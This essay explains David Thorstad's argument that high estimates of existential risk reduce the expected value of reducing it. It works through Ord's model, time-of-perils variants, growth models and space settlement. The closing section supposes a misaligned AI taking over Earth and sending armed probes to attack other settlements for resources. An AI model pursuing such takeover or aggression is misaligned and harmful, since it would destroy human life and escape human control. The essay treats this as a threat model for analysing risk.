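# Do high estimates of existential risk undermine the value of reducing it?

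## Why might a higher risk estimate make reducing the risk worth less?

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will go extinct or suffer a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Many people who think this risk is high also think that reducing it does more good than almost anything else. Since 2022 the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the first belief weakens the case for the second, because a species likely to die out later has less of a future to save.

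Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced the second belief. It compares peace, a war that kills 99% of all people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over the following centuries, but if everyone died, none of the people who might have lived later would ever exist.

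To turn Parfit's comparison into advice about what to do, we need expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If extinction would destroy billions of years of civilisation, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of one millionth of the value of that future, which is still enormous. Thorstad calls the resulting view the *astronomical value thesis*, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value. Its defenders often rank such work far above fighting poverty or disease.

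Thorstad uses the name *existential risk pessimism* for the view that existential risk this century is very high, and he sets the risk at 20% for illustration. Published estimates are similar. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with artificial intelligence (one in ten) and pandemics (one in thirty) as the largest parts. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk in February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers. He judged the risk from climate change lower, the risk from nuclear war higher and the picture for AI and pandemics mixed, and added that none of his figures had "moved that far". Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance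 that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". This is one researcher's judgement, but anyone who accepts it must put existential risk for the whole century at least as high.

### From Ord's draft to Thorstad's article

The mathematics behind Thorstad's argument comes from Ord, one of the best-known advocates of reducing existential risk. Ord's unpublished draft *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) presents a simple model in which the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Ord used the model to find which further assumptions would make that value vast. Tom Adamczewski's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017) is a longer exposition that spells out the equations and credits the model to Ord; a manuscript from January 2018 carries the name Thomas M. Sittler. Ord published a compressed version of the model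 as appendix E of *The Precipice*.

Thorstad (2022) used the model to argue against the pessimists in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper from March of that year. The article version, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* with the same core argument but one milder claim. Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best response is the *time of perils hypothesis*, the view that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this hypothesis "probably false" in the working paper's abstract, but argues only that it is "not well supported" in the article.

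In both versions of the argument, Thorstad grants the other side's usual ethical premises that acts are better or worse according to their expected consequences and that additional good lives make the world better. Critics of the astronomical value thesis more often attack one of these premises, but Thorstad wanted an argument that would challenge even pessimists who accept them.

### The Simple Model

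Ord's model, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model, makes three strong assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in each century it reaches. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows one.

Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity gets to the end of it, the expected value of the world is

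V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Because the risk never changes, people who survive this century will have a future worth V ahead of them, just as people do today. They will also have had this century, worth v. The world today is therefore worth the chance of survival times the sum of the two, V = (1 − r)(v + V), and solving for V gives the last expression, v(1 − r)/r. The world is worth 4v at a risk of 20% per century, 49v at 2%, and 999v at 0.1%.

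These futures are shorter than the ones that make extinction look astronomically bad. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity can expect 99 more centuries, and half of that expectation comes from futures of 69 centuries or less. Adamczewski remarks that unless the risk is extremely low, the long-term future on this model lasts hundreds of thousands of years, or at most millions.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries as it was. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v + V, which works out at v/r. Multiply the two and the value of the act is

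fr × v/r = fv.

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival at that level of risk is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is also 0.5v. A higher risk estimate means there is more risk to remove but a less valuable future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would add no more than v, the value of a single century.

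Adamczewski, following Ord, traces many informal arguments to what Ord called the trivial model, which helps explain why this surprises people. In that model, the future is worth (1 − R)A, where A is the value of humanity fulfilling its whole potential and R is the total risk that it never does. Reducing R by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of A, and A is immense. The mistake is to use this century's risk as R. Surviving until 2100 achieves A only if nothing destroys humanity later, and anyone who expects a 20% risk in every century should think that very unlikely.

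### What counts as the same reduction

The exact cancellation depends on comparing cuts that remove equal *fractions* of the risk. The result changes under other comparisons, as the table shows. Each entry is the value of cutting the risk in this century only, with the risk in later centuries staying at its original level.

| Cut in this century's risk | Starting from 20% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
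| By half | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| By one percentage point | 0.05v | 0.5v |
| Down to 1% | 0.95v | 0.5v |

All three cuts in the right-hand column lower the risk from 2% to 1%, but those in the middle column differ greatly in size. A one-point cut from 20% leaves a 19% risk this century and a short future after it, so it is worth a tenth of what the optimist gains from a one-point cut. A cut from 20% to 1% removes nineteen points, and on this comparison the pessimist gains nearly twice as much as the optimist.

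Ord works with fractions because he expects the last points of risk to be the hardest to remove. Someone facing a 2% risk cannot expect to remove a whole point as easily as someone facing 20%. Thorstad considers the opposite objection, that going from 20% to 10% may be harder than going from 2% to 1%, so comparing equal numbers of points may be fairer. He replies that this only makes things worse for the pessimist, and the second row of the table supports this. He does not discuss the comparison in the third row, which is the one that favours pessimism.

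In all three cases, removing some number of points is worth that number times v/r, so a higher estimate makes an effort more valuable only if the number of points it removes grows more than proportionally with the risk. Whether it does depends on the work. A medical technology that would stop half of all engineered pandemics, whatever their number, removes a fraction of the risk. Eliminating a single hazard of known size removes a fixed number of points, however dangerous everything else may be. Bringing a dangerous industry up to a fixed safety standard comes closer to lowering the risk to a given end level. It is plausible that efforts normally remove a fraction, but a pessimist could reasonably dispute this.

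Even winning that dispute would not save the astronomical value thesis. In the Simple Model, reducing risk in this century alone can't be worth more than v, because nobody can remove more risk than there is.

### Pessimism about which centuries?

Ord's one in six and the conference's 19% are estimates for a single century, but the Simple Model applies such a figure to every century. A person can easily accept a high estimate for one century while rejecting the assumption that the risk will stay that high. Ord himself thinks we should aim for "existential security", a future state in which risk is low and stays low.

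Thorstad's own definitions of pessimism vary. In the article, it is a view about risk in "this century". In a short summary for an Oxford ethics blog, also titled *High Risk, Low Reward*, it is a view about "per-century levels" of risk. In an online discussion of the paper, he acknowledged that readers had complained about both definitions and that he had not found a better one. They found the first clumsy because he had to keep repeating that the later risk was constant, and they objected that the second misdescribed what people like Ord believe.

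The value of reducing risk this century depends on how that risk compares with the risk in later centuries. If the risk is r₁ this century and r in each later one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × r₁ to the chance of survival. Survival is worth v/r, which depends only on the later risk, so the cut is worth fv × r₁/r. If this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 2%, halving the present risk is worth 5v, ten times the figure in the Simple Model. With the two risks reversed, halving the present risk is worth 0.05v.

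A higher estimate of this century's risk, taken alone, makes reducing that risk more valuable, as common sense suggests, but a higher estimate for later centuries makes it less valuable. The Simple Model assumes that the risk is the same in every century, so the two effects cancel. Thorstad's challenge is therefore strongest against someone who expects the risk to stay high. Someone who thinks it is high only for now has a reply, provided there is some reason to expect it to fall later.

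### What remains valuable

Even on the Simple Model, reducing existential risk can be very good. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, as much as ten years of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad agrees, and has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. But it no longer follows that any reduction, however tiny, must outweigh every other good cause. Thorstad gives the example of an act that cuts the risk by one trillionth. If eight billion people are alive throughout, a century contains about 800 billion years of human life. A trillionth of that is less than ten months of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

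Reducing existential risk also benefits people alive today. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, without relying on any claim about the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have similarly argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments apply to road safety, would justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even if future generations count for nothing. Thorstad accepts that his models do little to weaken the case for work that can be justified this way.

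For these benefits, a higher risk estimate does strengthen the case. Halving a 20% risk of everyone dying saves about 800 million present lives in expectation, compared with about 80 million for halving a 2% risk. The same pattern appears in the Simple Model. Halving a 20% risk gains 0.1v in this century and 0.4v in later ones, while halving a 2% risk gains 0.01v and 0.49v. The total is 0.5v in both cases, but more of it comes in this century when the risk is higher.

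### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. One justification is pure time preference, the view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later, which many philosophers find hard to defend. Another is uncertainty about whether the benefits will ever arrive. The factor (1 − r) in the Simple Model discounts for this uncertainty, since a benefit in the tenth century from now is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it.

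A risk of 20% per century amounts to a discount rate of only about 0.22% a year, far below the several per cent that economists commonly apply. Even so, only 11% of the value remains after ten centuries, and about one part in five billion after a hundred. Thorstad infers that people who want to resist giving the far future overwhelming weight may not need pure time preference, because high and lasting extinction risk could also reduce that weight.

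Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result in economics. *The Paradox of Doom* models people who each face a constant risk of dying, m, and share a constant risk of extinction, M. A purely selfish person discounts for both risks, multiplying next period's welfare by (1 − M)(1 − m). People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can offset the risk of dying by having children, but nothing offsets the risk of extinction. If births just replace deaths, only the factor (1 − M) is left. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will grow more impatient, and so less willing to invest in anything long-term, including preventing extinction.

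Growiec and Prettner's argument only partly resembles Thorstad's. They mainly explain why societies invest too little in prevention, whereas Thorstad asks how much good prevention would do. Their model also contains no decision about spending on prevention; they infer the paradox from the rise in impatience. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, since people could then approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. This exception is wide, because anyone who proposes such a measure presumably believes that it would work.

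Longtermism holds, roughly, that the best things people can do today are those that most benefit the far future, and its defenders often give reducing existential risk as their leading example. Thorstad concludes that if risk is high and will stay high, this example may be too weak to support longtermism. He adds that both sides of the debate over existential risk may have been strengthening their opponents' case. Those who want more effort to reduce the risk have stressed how great it is, and sceptics have played it down, but in his models the effort is more worthwhile when the risk is lower.

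The other conclusion concerns consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever has the best consequences. Critics have long complained that it demands too much, since it seems to require the comfortable to give much of what they own to the poor. Longtermist reasoning makes the demand stranger, because it seems to direct the money to people who do not yet exist instead of to today's poor. Thorstad argues that if humanity may well not last long enough for those people to be born, a consequentialist has more reason to spend on people alive now. This weakens the objection about favoring future people, but doesn't address the older objection that consequentialism demands too much.

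## Which assumptions would restore the high value of reducing risk?

In the Simple Model, reducing this century's risk is worth at most v, the value of one century at today's level. That limit depends on three assumptions: every century is equally good, the risk never changes, and an action affects the risk in only one century. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad relaxes these assumptions to see whether a pessimist can recover the astronomical value thesis.

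A shortcut that the mathematician David Holmes pointed out to Thorstad makes most of the calculations easy. Everything that counts in these models depends on humanity surviving this century, which has probability 1 − r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises that probability by fr, and the expected value of the whole future, V, rises in the same proportion:

value of the cut = V × fr/(1 − r).

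If existential risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth one fortieth of V. The cut therefore has astronomical value for the pessimist only if V, the expected value of the future, is astronomical despite the risk.

### Centuries that become more valuable

Future centuries may be more valuable than this one because they may contain more people, who live longer and better lives. Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so that the tenth century is worth 10v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth, the tenth century is worth 100v and the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives the value of a 10% cut and includes cubic growth, under which the tenth century is worth 1,000v.

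| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | about 73,500v | about 75 million v |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes a relative cut in risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. The best centuries come late, and at a 20% risk per century humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries. Without growth, the value of a relative cut doesn't depend on the level of risk. With linear growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value the cut 100 times less than someone who puts it at 0.2%, and with quadratic growth about 11,000 times less.

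Value might grow cubically because a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. Thorstad thinks cubic growth is a very strong assumption. It makes the model's twentieth century worth 8,000v and its hundredth worth a million v, and he says most economists would not accept a model in which value keeps growing this way. The few academics who use cubic growth tend to apply it to the very distant future. On a pessimist's estimate of risk, most of the expected value comes from the next ten or twenty centuries, when the settlement of space may have barely begun. Even if cubic growth began today, the pessimist's cut in risk would be worth only 60.5v.

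Mark Xu objected, in an online discussion of the paper, that these curves have the wrong shape. A civilisation that wants resources might expand extremely fast until it runs out of room, so the value of a century would rise steeply and then level off. Xu thought the final level could be more than a billion times today's, because humanity now uses so little of the sun's energy. Thorstad replied that he had not explicitly considered this kind of growth and invited Xu to work it out.

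The calculation supports Xu. Suppose every century from the next one onwards is worth a billion v, and the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. If humanity survives this century, it will survive four more on average, worth 4 billion v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth about 80 million v. If the risk were a constant 2%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 98 million v. The higher risk estimate lowers the value by less than a fifth, and the value is astronomical in both cases.

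The result depends on when the jump in value comes and how large it is. Counting this century as the first, if the jump comes in the twentieth, the pessimist's reduction in risk is worth about 1.4 million v. If it comes in the fiftieth, the reduction is worth about 1,800v, and by the hundredth the jump adds almost nothing. A thousandfold jump next century would make the reduction worth just 80v.

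A billionfold jump within a century or two is a strong assumption. If value rose in proportion to energy use, humanity would need roughly 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nearly all the growth would have to happen in space. Welfare might also rise much more slowly than energy use. But Thorstad's finding that growth alone does little to raise the value of reducing risk for pessimists holds only for gradual growth. Someone who expects a sudden and enormous expansion can accept a permanently high risk and still think that reducing it has astronomical value.

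### Reductions that last

An action today could also lower the risk in later centuries, for instance by founding a lasting institution. Suppose it removed all risk for the next N centuries, and then the old risk returned. Humanity would gain N safe centuries and then face the same prospects as it does now, so the action would be worth N times v. To be worth a million v, it would have to keep humanity perfectly safe for a million centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now will last, or leave successors, for millions of years.

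He then grants the pessimist an even stronger assumption, that one action cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever. The value of the world rises from v(1 − r)/r to the same expression with (1 − f)r in place of r. The difference is

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk starts at 20%, a permanent 10% cut lowers it to 18% and is worth five-ninths of v, while a permanent 90% cut lowers it to 2% and is worth 45v. If the risk starts at 0.2%, the same two cuts are worth about 56v and 4,500v. Making a cut permanent adds little value for a pessimist, who expects only a few centuries in which to benefit from it. A permanent 10% cut is worth less than six times as much as the same cut for this century alone when the risk is 20%, but more than 550 times as much when the risk is 0.2%.

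The value of a permanent cut grows without bound as f approaches 1. Ending all risk forever would be infinitely valuable, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. Permanently lowering the risk from 20% to one in a million per century would be worth about a million v, but hardly anyone claims that a single action today could achieve this. It is more plausible that humanity will become safe through the work of many generations, and that the task for now is to survive until then.

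### A danger that ends

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk stays at r per century for a perilous period of N centuries, counting this one. If humanity survives them all, which has probability (1 − r)^N, the risk drops permanently to a much lower level s, the post-peril risk. The Simple Model then applies with risk s, so the value of the future from that point on is V_SAFE = v(1 − s)/s. At a post-peril risk of 0.1% per century, V_SAFE is 999v.

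The expected value of the world today has a part for the perilous centuries and a part for the safe ones:

V = v(1 − r)[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^N × V_SAFE.

Multiplying this by fr/(1 − r), as in Holmes's shortcut, gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE.

The first term is the value the cut adds during the perilous period. It is always smaller than fv, the value of the same cut in the Simple Model, because it leaves out every century after the N-th. The second term is the value the cut adds afterwards. It equals fr, the rise in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad calls this term the "crucial factor" because only this term can be large.

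Suppose the risk is 20% per century during a perilous period of two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, and that this century's risk is cut by a tenth. The first term is then 0.036v. The second is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v, because the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next one. Thorstad's table gives the value of the same cut for other lengths of the perilous period and other levels of post-peril risk, with the risk during the perilous period kept at 20%.

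| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The text of the article gives 160v for two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the table both give 16v.)

Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis can restore the high value of reducing risk for pessimists only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He illustrates the first condition with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on improving it. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so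 they do better to make their remaining days as good as possible. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity in the second person's position.

The second condition is more demanding than it looks, because natural risks alone may be too high to meet it. Ord put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 over the next century, which matches the bottom row of the table. So if humanity ended every danger of its own making within two centuries but did nothing about the natural ones, a 10% cut in risk today would be worth 160v, which is large but probably not astronomical. For the cut to be worth a million v, the risk after those two centuries would have to be about one in 60 million per century.

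Thorstad adds that growth in value could make the 160v astronomical. He finds it very hard to see how any further change to the model could make the value of reducing risk astronomical if the perilous period approaches 50 centuries or the post-peril risk approaches 1%. This is too strong, at least for the post-peril risk. If safe centuries are worth a billion v each, as Xu thought possible, and the perilous period lasts only two centuries, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 1.6 billion v even with a post-peril risk of 1%.

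### When pessimism makes the cut more valuable

The time of perils can also reverse the relation between pessimism and the value of reducing risk. The risk enters the crucial factor as r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is the probability that humanity would die out this century but, if it got through, would survive all the other perilous centuries. Preventing extinction now leads to a safe future only in that case. A higher r makes it more likely that humanity needs saving this century, but less likely that it will survive the rest of the perilous period.

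The first effect is stronger when r is small. A commenter on Thorstad's argument worked out that the crucial factor rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. With two perilous centuries, a higher estimate makes the cut more valuable until the risk reaches 50% per century. The turning point is 20% with five such centuries and 5% with twenty.

Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.1% and the cut is again 10%. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, raising the estimate of r from 2% to 20% raises the value of the cut from about 2v to 16v. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same change lowers the value from about 1.4v to 0.4v. The cut is worth more at 20% than at 2% when the perilous period lasts at most twelve centuries.

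Absolute reductions are less favourable to the pessimist, but most of the disadvantage disappears if the perilous period is short. In the Simple Model, a one-percentage-point cut is worth ten times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 2%. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the same cut is worth about 8v at 20% and 9.8v at 2%. The gap is smaller because most of the value lies in the centuries after the peril, which the pessimist thinks humanity is somewhat less likely to reach but expects to last just as long.

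### Combining the assumptions

Thorstad mostly changes one assumption at a time. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines these changes in a more general model. The model works in years instead of centuries and lets both the risk and the value differ from year to year. Persistence, Muñoz Morán's term for how long an action keeps the risk down, can be one year or more.

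In one worked example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Every year has the same value, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for just the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

The main results cover twenty scenarios, which combine four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. In one of the risk patterns, humanity faces two "great filters", periods of unusually high risk with safer times after each. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. The table gives part of the results for a much smaller action that cuts the existing risk by 0.01 per cent for five years. The unit is one year of the world at its present value. Logistic growth means a rapid rise that levels off, as in Xu's objection.

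| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponentially falling | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest of these values amounts to a little over four hours of the present world, and the largest to more than 50,000 years. If value is constant, a time of perils makes the action about 18 times more valuable than constant risk does. If risk is constant, logistic growth makes the action about 360,000 times more valuable than constant value does, which supports Xu's point that a fast enough rise in value can make reducing risk highly valuable even if risk never falls. Cubic growth adds little under constant risk but a great deal in a time of perils, because humanity has to survive for a very long time to benefit from it.

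A second filter lowers the value of reducing risk by only about 18%, because it adds just one more dangerous period to survive. If humanity had to pass ten filters, each with a 20% risk, it would have only a 13% chance of surviving the nine after the first, and getting through the first would be worth correspondingly less. When value is constant, exponentially falling risk adds only about 5% to the value of reducing risk, so a downward trend raises it little unless the trend is steep.

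How long a cut in risk lasts also matters, but with diminishing returns. If risk and value are both constant, a cut that lasts 50 years is worth about 47 times as much as one that lasts a year, but extending it from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only nine. In a time of perils with constant value, the same extension multiplies it by less than four, since little risk is left to cut once the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce the risk for more than 50 years, because political and technological change wears away their effects and someone else might have taken the same step a few years later anyway.

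*How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the report, concluded that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each resting on many assumptions. It also stressed that the value is finite in all twenty scenarios, even if the universe lasts for ever. A reader's comment, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, attributed this to the minimum level of risk the report assumes. The chance of extinction in the report never falls below 1 in 10,000 a year, even after the time of perils. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10^43.

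One in 10,000 a year is about 1% per century, the highest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table. People who believe in a time of perils usually hope for a much lower risk, so the report's figures for that scenario probably understate what they would claim. Muñoz Morán notes that the proof of finite value fails if the risk falls exponentially towards zero. Suppose it starts at 20% and halves every century. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of never dying out, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises that chance by 1.6 percentage points. The value of the cut would be infinite unless physical limits, such as the finite amount of space humanity can ever reach, capped the future's value.

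## Is there reason to expect the danger to end soon?

Pessimists can use the time of perils hypothesis to defend the value of reducing risk only if the danger ends within a few centuries and very little risk remains afterwards. Thorstad thinks pessimists will have trouble justifying this claim. They say the risk is high because humanity has invented technologies with unprecedented power to destroy. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. *High risk, low reward* argues that to avoid this conclusion, pessimists have to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage what it invents.

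This challenge doesn't show that the risk will stay high. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the risk was far lower than 20% per century for most of that time. A lasting jump to 20% would break with that history as much as a jump followed by a fall. New technology can also protect people, as vaccines do. But Thorstad is right that a fall in risk needs an explanation, and pessimists have looked for one in wisdom, wealth, space settlement and AI.

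### Growing wiser

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the "time of perils", thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. If so, the danger might end once wisdom catches up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person does not.

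Thorstad complains that nobody has explained why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would lower the risk so far and so fast. To get from 20% per century to 0.01%, the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000. He looks at two of the virtues Ord discusses. A country that has 5% of the world's people and cares only about its own citizens has one twentieth as much incentive to prevent extinction as the whole world does, so uniting it with all the others would raise that incentive at most twentyfold. To encourage patience, some governments have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future generations. These have helped, particularly on climate change, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

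The twentyfold limit is weaker than it looks. Only India and China contain at least 5% of the world's population, not many countries, as Thorstad says. Britain has less than 1%, so unity could multiply its incentive by more than a hundred. The calculation also leaves out rivalry between countries. They build nuclear weapons largely because they fear each other, and a united world would have less reason to build them, so unity might reduce the risk by much more than it raised the incentive. Even so, nobody has given a good reason to expect the world to unite within a few centuries, and Thorstad's main complaint still holds.

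### Growing richer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could rise and then fall as economies grow. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, known as a "Kuznets curve", rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once it is rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment.

His model divides the economy into a sector that produces goods to consume and a sector that produces safety. Each uses labour and its own technology. The risk of catastrophe in each period is

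k × C^ε / H^β,

where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and k, ε and β are positive constants. If ε is 2 and β is 1, for example, doubling consumption quadruples the risk, and society must quadruple its safety output to bring the risk back down.

Richer societies spend more on safety for two reasons. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, so they give up less by moving workers and researchers into the safety sector. They also have more to lose, because extinction would end better lives. If these effects are strong enough, the risk rises, peaks, then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years. Aschenbrenner suggests that we are now advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. But if consumption raises the risk much faster than safety output lowers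 it, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has two main objections. The first is that, although burning more fuel does worsen climate change, the risks pessimists fear from AI and engineered pandemics come from advances in technology rather than from consumption. In Aschenbrenner's model, technology is an input to both sectors, so the model's results about consumption may not apply to technology. The second is that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Full protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but Ord and others warn against developing one because people might use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth.

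The other objection is that the model assumes society divides its resources optimally. Preventing extinction benefits every country, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Short election cycles and common biases make neglect even more likely, and pessimists themselves say the world spends far too little on prevention.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, revised the model and said in a footnote that they believed it withstood Thorstad's criticism. Technology now drives the risk directly. The risk per unit of time is

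k × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction that it does consume. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as consumption lost to bans on dangerous products. If x stays the same, every advance in technology raises the risk. At first a planner who wants the best outcome makes no sacrifice at all. Later, as society grows richer, the planner lowers x fast enough for the risk to fall. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough, so that doubling people's consumption cuts the value of one more unit by more than half.

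This answers the objection about consumption, but only by assuming that β is greater than α. The assumption means that society can always reduce the risk by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Someone who expects future inventions to create risk faster than any precaution can reduce it would reject that assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by noting that without it, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. That gives us a reason to hope the assumption is true, but no evidence that it is. The revised model also doesn't include a separate safety technology that could increase the risk, as asteroid deflection might.

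The objection about optimal policy still stands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their results depend on policy being optimal, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy falls far short of that. However, the planner in their model doesn't need to care much about the distant future, since the results hold even if the planner discounts future welfare by 2% a year.

In the paper's numerical illustration, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. The risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, or a third per century, and takes roughly eighteen centuries to reach 0.01% per century. Thorstad's model keeps the risk at 20% per century throughout the perilous period, so a period that long would leave almost no hope of survival. In the paper's illustration, the risk is about 14%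 over the next century and falls steadily after that. Cutting the next century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of lasting survival by about one percentage point. Today's efforts can therefore matter a great deal even if the danger does not end suddenly, provided the risk keeps falling.

Stopping technological progress would not make humanity safe in this model. If society froze at a level of technology that carried a risk of 0.1% a year, extinction would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add in the abstract of a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually positive and may well be high.

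### Settling other worlds

A species that lives on many planets should be harder to wipe out than one confined to a single planet. For this reason, Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to spread into space. Thorstad replies that settlement protects mainly against natural dangers. Asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts natural risk at only one in 10,000, less than 0.1% of his estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that settlers on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth, or keep out a pathogen able to kill everyone here.

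How much protection humanity gains from having many settlements depends on how many dangers could reach all of them. Suppose there were ten self-sufficient settlements, each with a 20% risk of destruction per century. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of something that kills people everywhere, the risk of extinction per century would be at least 1%, however many settlements there were. Ord thinks that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a danger of this kind.

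Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disagrees, arguing that an AI sent as information needs someone to receive it, and some settlements would refuse contact. People might leave Earth to get away from everyone else or to preserve the species. War between distant worlds would be difficult and usually pointless. Humanity could have a vast future even if only a minority of settlements survived.

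Readers objected that a hostile AI could send armed probes to attack settlements, since even today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements would also be fragile, and might depend on Earth for manufactured goods. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers, and that the settlers might see the probes coming. But an AI that wanted all the solar system's resources would have an ordinary motive to attack them. Rendall's argument is stronger for settlements around other stars, where distance could give years of warning.

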